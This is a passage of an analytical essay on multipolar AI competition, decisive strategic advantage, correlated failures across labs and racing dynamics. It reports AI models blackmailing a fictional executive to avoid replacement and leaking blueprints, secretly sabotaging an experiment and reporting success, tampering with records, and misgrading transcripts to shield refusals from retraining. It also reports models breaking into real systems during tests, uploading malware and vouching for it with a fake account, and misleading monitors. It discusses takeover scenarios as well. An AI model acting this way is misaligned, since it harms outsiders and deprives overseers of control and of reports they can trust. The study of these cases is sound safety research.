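Kokotajlo's estimate of a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is the only one in this debate that can be compared with measured lags. He divided 30 years of the industrial era by a speed-up of 100 or 10. To get the 30 years, he imagined wars between armies from different dates and rated the armies like chess players, so that a side 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world around 1910. When he withdrew the argument that a company could easily maintain such a lead, he still stood by this part of it.

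OpenAI and Google are at most about a month behind Anthropic. A one-month lag would matter as much as a 30-year lag did in the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 360 times as fast as it was then. Moonshot is three months behind, which would require a speed-up of 120 times. If Chinese models are really eight to ten months behind, as open-weight models are on private tests, a speed-up of 36 to 45 times would be enough. Only this last speed-up is within Christiano's range of 10 to 100. The leading American company is therefore not far enough ahead of its American rivals for this, but the United States might be far enough ahead of China.

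This doesn't mean that the United States could dominate China now. The world economy isn't growing 36 times as fast as it did in the nineteenth century, and an eight-month lead on a coding test isn't an eight-month lead in submarines. The lags might also change during such a speed-up. They could shrink, as in Kokotajlo's correction, or grow if only the leader had automated its research. The comparison shows that lags as long as those of 2026 don't rule out a decisive lead, though they are too short to give anyone one now.

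The 30-year figure is also doubtful. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan, although it was far stronger than its opponents. Industrial countries have technology thousands of years ahead of that of the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, and outsiders have still not managed to establish peaceful contact. These examples reflect limits on what a country is willing to do more than limits on what it could do, so a leader that didn't care about casualties would need a smaller lead.

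### What rivals could do about it

The people Kokotajlo paraphrased in 2019 expected coalitions to form against any front-runner. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face, so it is harder to pool than trade. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. His first reply is weaker now, because compute has proved so important and companies already rent it from one another. By Epoch's estimates, the four developers trailing OpenAI together had two and a half times its compute at the end of 2025. It is less clear that they would notice a front-runner pulling ahead in time, since one with an unreleased model might look no different from the others.

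*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, examines the idea that China would sabotage American work on artificial superintelligence (ASI) before it could be used against China, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to missile strikes. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. China might also do nothing because it expects to catch up, perhaps by stealing the model, but with far fewer chips it couldn't run as many copies.

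An AI lead is harder to turn into a decisive military advantage over a country with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state such an advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability and could also stop a nuclear power from retaliating. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the follower has to prepare its defence after its own takeoff begins. But submarines with nuclear missiles already exist, so they protect a country however far behind it is in AI, unless the leader can find them.

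*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) is an interview with two security researchers who think AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, in an ocean that blocks radar and is full of noise. Truck-mounted missiles can hide in tunnels or among decoys, and some countries have arrangements to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal, the remaining 5 percent could still do terrible damage to American cities. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a president would have to trust an AI's prediction that it would work. Winter-Levy does see a danger if AI improves faster than countries can adapt their forces, as it would in a fast takeoff.

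All this is reassuring about the risk of one country conquering another, but less so about a misaligned AI, which might not mind losing a few cities and might never start an open war. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably secure victory for the country that built it.

### Companies or countries

By the time of the review, Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead in technology and then easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think smaller entities such as companies could plausibly do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company doesn't need to fight the US government if it can take the government over, with AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He worried most about a version in which AI systems have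 already taken over the company.

Christiano has since become much more worried about governments losing control. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nothing slows development. He also warned that China could steal such a system halfway through an intelligence explosion, and wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Such a theft would keep the world multipolar, but it alarms Christiano because the American companies could then no longer risk slowing down. His forecast could also come true if three companies had such systems in the same month and none had a decisive advantage over the other two.

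If only states can gain a decisive advantage, it matters whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are three competitors or parts of one American bloc. Delaney treats the United States as a single actor for simplicity, but notes that private companies make many of the key decisions, and expects the government to take a more active part if China starts to interfere. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on this question. The order against Fable 5 in June showed that the government could take a leading model off the market. It had probably lifted the order by the start of July, which would explain why a Moonshot employee counted only 15 days between Fable's release and Kimi K3's. In December, three federal security bodies issued a joint statement about new discoveries in cryptography, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued another. Both groups urged a rapid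 move to new encryption (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*).

The government can stop a release, and it can get companies to cooperate when their interests coincide. It hasn't publicly made them share research, pool their chips or work on one model, so they remain separate developers. They would act as one developer only if the government took charge, most likely in a crisis with China. That could happen quickly, and it would give the government control of the five developers with the most compute in Epoch's estimates. The nearest rival bloc would be three months behind on public tests and perhaps eight to ten months behind on private ones.

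Claim 3, that no system gains a decisive strategic advantage, holds as of December 2026. No developer is known to be more than a month or so ahead of the next, and none could defeat a nuclear power. But the claim hasn't yet faced its real test, which is AI that does AI research as well as the people who build it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is getting closer to that level. The claim also seems more likely to keep holding for companies than for countries. An American company would have to pull ahead of two rivals with similar models and similar numbers of chips, while the United States already leads other countries in both.

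## Whether several developers catch each other's failures

The hopeful argument for a multipolar world is that, as long as no developer is far ahead, a misaligned AI system has to deal with other systems about as capable as itself. Each additional developer is another chance to notice a fault while it is still mild, much as Garfinkel expected gradual progress to give early warnings. Customers and testers can compare models, which puts pressure on a developer whose model cheats more than the others. If one developer's system becomes dangerous, people can use another's to detect it, repair the damage or fight back. Even if both systems were too powerful for humans to control, human help might decide which of them won.

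The last part works only if at least one capable system remains trustworthy when another fails. That depends on how similar the developers are.

### An example with five developers

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five developers fail or none do, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all five fail are both 10 percent.

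Whether five developers are safer than one therefore depends on how many of them must fail to cause a disaster. If one failure is enough, for example because a single system could start a pandemic, five independent developers make disaster about four times as likely as one developer would. If all five must fail, because any sound system can stop the bad ones, independence almost eliminates the risk.

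That second result is fragile. Suppose part of each developer's 10 percent comes from a fault that would affect all five at once, such as a flaw in a training method they share, and the rest is independent.

| Part of the 10 percent risk that is shared | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.001% |
| 1 percentage point | 39% | 1% |
| 5 percentage points | 28% | 5% |
| All of it | 10% | 10% |

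A shared risk of one percentage point makes it a thousand times more likely that all five developers fail, so even slight similarity between them removes most of the protection of having several. The chance that at least one fails hardly changes, so most of the added danger of having several remains.

Having several developers looks better than having one to someone who expects most AI systems to be unsafe. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of building a safe system, five independent developers instead of one would raise the chance of at least one safe system from 10 percent to 41 percent. But even if one system were safe, the other four would usually be unsafe.

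### How alike the models' mistakes are

Different developers' models probably have similar faults, because developers train on much the same internet text and copy each other's methods, and followers often train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, they agreed 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options and both models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Some of this may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure in *Great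 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that Anthropic published in 2025, comes closer to measuring misalignment than exam errors do. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email and told them to serve American interests. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers blocked more ethical ways to avoid being replaced, for instance by implying in the emails that colleagues had already failed to change his mind. In a second scenario, the model wasn't going to be replaced, but its goal conflicted with the company's new direction, and a supposed rival that shared its goal asked for secret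 defence blueprints. The researchers ran each model through each scenario 100 times.

| Model | Developer | Blackmailed the executive | Leaked the blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | 6% |
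| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. The first five models in the table would therefore all look safe in ordinary use. But if each were put in the blackmail scenario, all five would resort to blackmail 47 percent of the time, even if their outcomes were independent. Models can fail together without coordinating or closely resembling each other, as long as the same situation triggers the failure in each.

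Knowing which company developed a model helped little in predicting its behavior. Blackmail rates among Anthropic's own models ranged from 10 to 96 percent, as wide a range as among the other companies' models that blackmailed at all. Anthropic had also adjusted the scenarios until two of its Claude models misbehaved, and didn't search for situations in which other companies' models would misbehave but Claude wouldn't. The tests could therefore reveal faults shared by all developers' models, but were likely to miss faults found only in a competitor's.

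In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found results that varied more between models. They ran new scenarios 20 times per model on models from six developers. In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 made one undisclosed change, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Every model sometimes interfered without permission but told the team.

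In another scenario, the founder of a failing company wanted help keeping his investors from finding out about a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers had refined the scenarios by testing them on particular models. Still, the hope that developers will catch each other's failures depends on situations like this, in which some systems fail badly and others don't.

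### One test company and four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during security tests. Most of these cases trace back to Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for all four developers. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The network should have been sealed off from the internet, but it wasn't. Some of the invented target companies shared a name with a real company, so models attacked the real one. Irregular regards the breaches by all four developers' models as a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

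This was a correlated failure because the developers had all hired the same contractor. Their separate staff, models and safety teams gave no protection against its mistake. The models also had a tendency in common, since all of them attacked whatever they could reach.

The models differed more in what they did next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. It took passwords and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and uploaded the package. Fifteen real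 systems installed it within about an hour. A third, internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Gemini broke into three companies. It found login details for two of them in public software repositories and guessed the third's password, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google says Gemini took no information and withdrew each time it found it was in the wrong place. Meta has given less detail about its own case, confirming only that its Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company.

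Google's model may have been the best behaved, but the evidence is not conclusive. When Anthropic later reran its internal model from various points in the incident, the model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Gemini's three withdrawals are better evidence than a single withdrawal, but they rest on Google's account.

The way these cases came to light is the best evidence that developers can catch failures that others have missed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and within a day it had found the three break-ins. It alerted Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website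 in one of its tests. OpenAI's disclosure had apparently prompted the search that led to this second OpenAI incident being found. One discovery was able to reach all four companies through the shared supplier that had spread the fault.

| Developer | Break-in | Developer found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (early Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | September |
| Anthropic (three other models) | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
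| Google | May | end of July | 18 September |
| OpenAI (Irregular's test) | unclear | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | unclear | late July | 5 August |

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, was surprised by how long detection took and by the lack of real-time monitoring. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

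### What outside comparisons reveal

Public comparisons now cover misbehaviour as well as ability. Lynch and colleagues ran the fraud scenario on 13 models. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each tampered with the records in 17 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Two models from the same company can also differ widely. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the records in 13 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

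With more runs, rates like these could help customers choose a model and give a company near the bottom a reason to improve. But they don't show whether the models fail independently. Two models that each misbehave in a tenth of runs might do so in the same situations or in completely different ones, and that overlap matters more than either rate to people who want to use one model to check another.

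The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, The Decoder reported. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid, and it didn't prompt any of the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

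### Checking a competitor's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but gave more false answers. The exchange subjected each company's models to tests it hadn't designed, but the models had already been released, so the tests couldn't have kept a dangerous one off the market.

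The strongest reason for such cross-checks comes from an experiment on AI judges. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' behaviour, and the grades can be used in training. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

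The researchers told the judges that a "no" would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. Five Claude judges then gave the wrong answer in 62 to 86 percent of calls. The error rate was 14 percent for Kimi K2.6, 12 for DeepSeek V4, 11 for GPT-5.5 and 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would discourage the behaviour in the transcript, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent. The judges' written reasoning sometimes stated the motive, which was to protect refusals they considered right.

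A company that grades its next model with its current one could therefore miss behaviour that the current model tends to defend. In this test, a competitor's model would have caught most of it. The result doesn't show that Claude is the least reliable judge in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and another company's judges might misjudge transcripts about something else. A stricter definition of following instructions also cut the Claude judges' errors to between 7 and 23 percent, although several of them often declined to answer instead.

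Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. It is unclear whether another developer's monitor would be harder to mislead, and it may not be, particularly if more capable models make increasingly similar mistakes.

Outside investigators can help even before they start work. In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR to review, it found a batch that its own search had missed, which contained the January break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information and initially runs for eight weeks.

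Outside testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. From 25 to 28 July, AISI tested models with their security filters off and internet access deliberately left on. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and when someone warned that the code was malware, it used a second fake account to vouch for it (Willison, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view (OpenAI, 2026), so one developer's failure contributed to another's.

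There is less evidence of a good system defending people against a bad one. So far, ordinary software and alert people have done at least as much of the defending as rival AI models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI, which had caused the damage, gave Hugging Face special access to its models to strengthen the platform's defences. PyPI's automatic security checks removed Mythos 5's package, and a human spotted the malicious code in AISI's test. But one of the 15 systems that installed the package belonged to a security company that scans for malware, and Mythos 5 used it to steal the company's credentials.

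### Seeing a warning and acting on it

Claim 4, that failures show early and in mild forms, mostly holds so far. Models blackmailed fictional executives in 2025, a year before models from four developers broke into real systems, and those break-ins did limited damage. Anthropic had also seen milder versions of the same faults before. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords.

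These warnings were clearer in hindsight. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, because none of its tests combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and a task that had no permitted solution. The company also misread the break-ins at first, and in July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had rerun the PyPI attack with stronger hints that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning.

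Google's judgement that Gemini "acted appropriately" may be right, but Anthropic's change of mind is a reason not to rely on a developer's first account of its own model. Others also can't learn from a failure that only its developer knows about. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July, decided that they didn't require public disclosure, and confirmed them in September only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of Ruby software, in May.

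Even a public warning may not change what others do. AISI began its test with open internet access four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The cases differed because OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, while AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. But the disclosure was already good evidence that models without their usual safeguards would attack real targets to finish a task.

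Anthropic acted faster, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later added monitors that can block an action as it happens. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The lower rate is real progress, but it is still far too high for a system with internet access. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

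The record is similar for blackmail. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original tests, but a year later new scenarios revealed sabotage, fraud and biased judging. Developers have fixed visible faults more reliably than the underlying causes. The early warnings that the reappraisers hoped for arrived, and having several developers helped to spread them. But most of the responses so far, such as better monitoring and tighter test environments, have required fairly small sacrifices compared with holding back a model that competitors could overtake.

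## What competition does to safety precautions

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival, and this risk is greater when the rival is one month behind than when it is three years behind. In 2013, Bostrom and two colleagues modeled how this pressure could lead to a disaster that every competitor wants to avoid. Their model has a single winner, so it fits the classic argument better than the world of 2026. Part of its logic still applies to competition with no end point, and developers have written the same logic into their own safety rules. But OpenAI slowed down in 2026 even though its rivals were about as close as they could be.

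### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because the race is over before they finish.

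A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capabilities range up to a maximum µ, which determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which hardly matters if µ is 10 but outweighs any difference in capability if µ is 0.1.

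Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its precautions on its own. The calculation is easiest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose all of them choose the same s, and one team considers cutting its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Gain and cost balance when

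s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to hurt it, while the gain from cutting precautions stays the same. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

In the model, teams take fewer precautions when they know more about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can take precautions while weak ones take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to limit its precautions so that the second-best team can't overtake it by taking fewer. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by the enmity, e, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead at maximum enmity runs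 an 80 percent risk of disaster. The table below uses the model's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the risk worse, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

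Nobody knows µ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Of the three versions, the one with public capabilities is closest to the situation in 2026, since anyone can compare the models on sale, although developers may have better ones in-house. A small capability gap between the leading developers does more damage in that version than in the other two.

### A race that never finishes

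The reappraisers doubted that the first powerful AI would settle everything. If it wouldn't, coming second is less of a loss, which the model represents as a lower e. A lower e removes much of the danger in the model, but not all of it. Suppose a rival's success is only a fifth as bad for a company as a disaster. Five teams with µ = 1 would then take full precautions if none of them knew any team's capability, including their own. If capabilities were public, the risk of disaster would still be 39 percent, because the best two of five teams are often close in capability.

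In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead of each other. They expected companies to remain tempted to skimp on safety if several were close together, nobody's lead was secure, and being first brought at least a moderate advantage. They conceded that being first might not bring that advantage, because a latecomer can use the leader's research and wait until it knows what customers and regulators want. The lead has changed frequently since 2024, which suggests that nobody's lead was secure, but also that companies can survive being overtaken.

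In a perpetual race, every developer releases models, so a careless one can cause a disaster even from fourth place. But repeated rounds give customers, courts and regulators time to punish carelessness, and let developers reward each other's restraint. Askell and colleagues warned that very fast progress could remove this advantage by making the race resemble a single round again.

### Level rivals and demanding customers

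Replying to a reader of his 2020 essay, Dafoe attributed the pressure to how close the rivals are. He described it as a slope, meaning how much a little more investment in winning raises the chance of winning. The slope is flat for a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort changes nothing, but it can be steep when two companies are level. A company on a steep slope loses more of its chance of winning when it puts effort into anything else, including safety. If Dafoe is right, three leaders about a month apart are under more pressure than a single dominant developer would be, which makes the multipolar world look worse than the unipolar one in this respect.

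The reader had objected that competition often makes products safer, because people will pay for a safe car or a safe cot. Even the slow spread of seat belts partly reflected what buyers wanted, since only 2 percent of Ford's customers bought them as a $27 option. Dafoe answered that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help a company win. If a coding model deletes customers' files, its developer will lose those customers, so competition gives the developer a reason to fix it. Developers have much less commercial reason to prevent harm to strangers, or harm that might come only with a later and more capable model.

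Customers, lawsuits and regulation can make that neglected part smaller. Askell and colleagues thought this was the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They expected all of these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect an AI model, and its developer may not understand it much better. Many of the victims would not be customers, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careless team that causes a disaster loses everything it could have won. The model therefore overstates how much reason companies have to be careful about any disaster they would survive.

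### What the safety frameworks allow

The three leading developers have each published rules for dangerous capabilities, and each has made an exception for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". But it also says OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. OpenAI promised to check first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

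That last condition is easier to meet for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, so a second one adds fairly little danger. But a second misaligned model could break out of its test environment regardless of what the first one does. An exception that is defensible for misuse could therefore be a mistake for misalignment.

Anthropic had put a similar exception into its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't ensure adequate safeguards in advance. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks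 the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind had already written in February 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

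The Charter applies to a careful rival and the 2025 exception to a careless one, so they don't contradict each other. Both leave OpenAI to judge which kind it faces. The Charter also seems to be written for a race with a single front-runner. If three companies are a month apart, each could reasonably think the others should assist it. OpenAI hasn't publicly invoked its promise to assist a rival, although forecasts as short as Patel's come close to the Charter's trigger.

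These documents are the most direct evidence that competition affects precautions, because the companies themselves name their rivals as the reason. Most of the clauses show only what a company is prepared to do. Anthropic's 2026 revision is stronger evidence, because the company withdrew a promise and cited what competitors might do.

Other changes coincided with intense competition but may have had other causes. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure from rivals could plausibly explain the shorter reviews, but OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, which take less time than human testing.

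### OpenAI slows down

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Its own framework therefore required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported what else it had done since its models broke into Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many other experiments until they met stricter security rules.

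OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. If these systems report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the model that broke into Hugging Face had run without such monitoring because the company underestimated it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

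The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. If it added that much to everything OpenAI does, it would be like having a sixth less compute, which would set OpenAI back just under a month by the lag formula and growth rates used earlier. The actual delay is shorter because the monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's work. But the three leaders are only about a month apart, so losing even half a month is a significant sacrifice.

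The slowdown didn't last long for customers. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by early September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and two smaller GPT-6 models followed that month. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

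OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision to hold the model back probably delayed its next big release by about a month. OpenAI made that decision even though, on Dafoe's account, the pressure to release should be strongest when rivals are as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were then.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had a month-old flagship to sell. The August pause is better evidence of restraint, because another break-in would mainly have harmed outsiders like Hugging Face, though OpenAI also had its reputation and possible legal claims to consider.

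Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that cynics might say the companies slowed down because they were short of compute, wanted to control spending before selling shares to the public, or hoped to shut out newcomers. These explanations are hard to rule out from outside. OpenAI's own reasons were the break-in and Astra's hacking ability, not its rivals. The pause and the shelved model therefore show that competition didn't prevent a precaution, at least when the delay was a matter of weeks, but they don't show that competition changed one.

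### Slowing down together

A company that expects to lose ground by slowing down alone may still be willing to slow down if its rivals do too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman were writing about states, but in the summer of 2026 many people at AI companies described their own situation in much the same way.

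In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI research when necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Their statement is good evidence that the pressure exists, because they experience it first hand and some help decide how to respond to it. But they didn't name a precaution that any company had dropped because of it, and a company that intended to race regardless would also have reason to blame its competitors.

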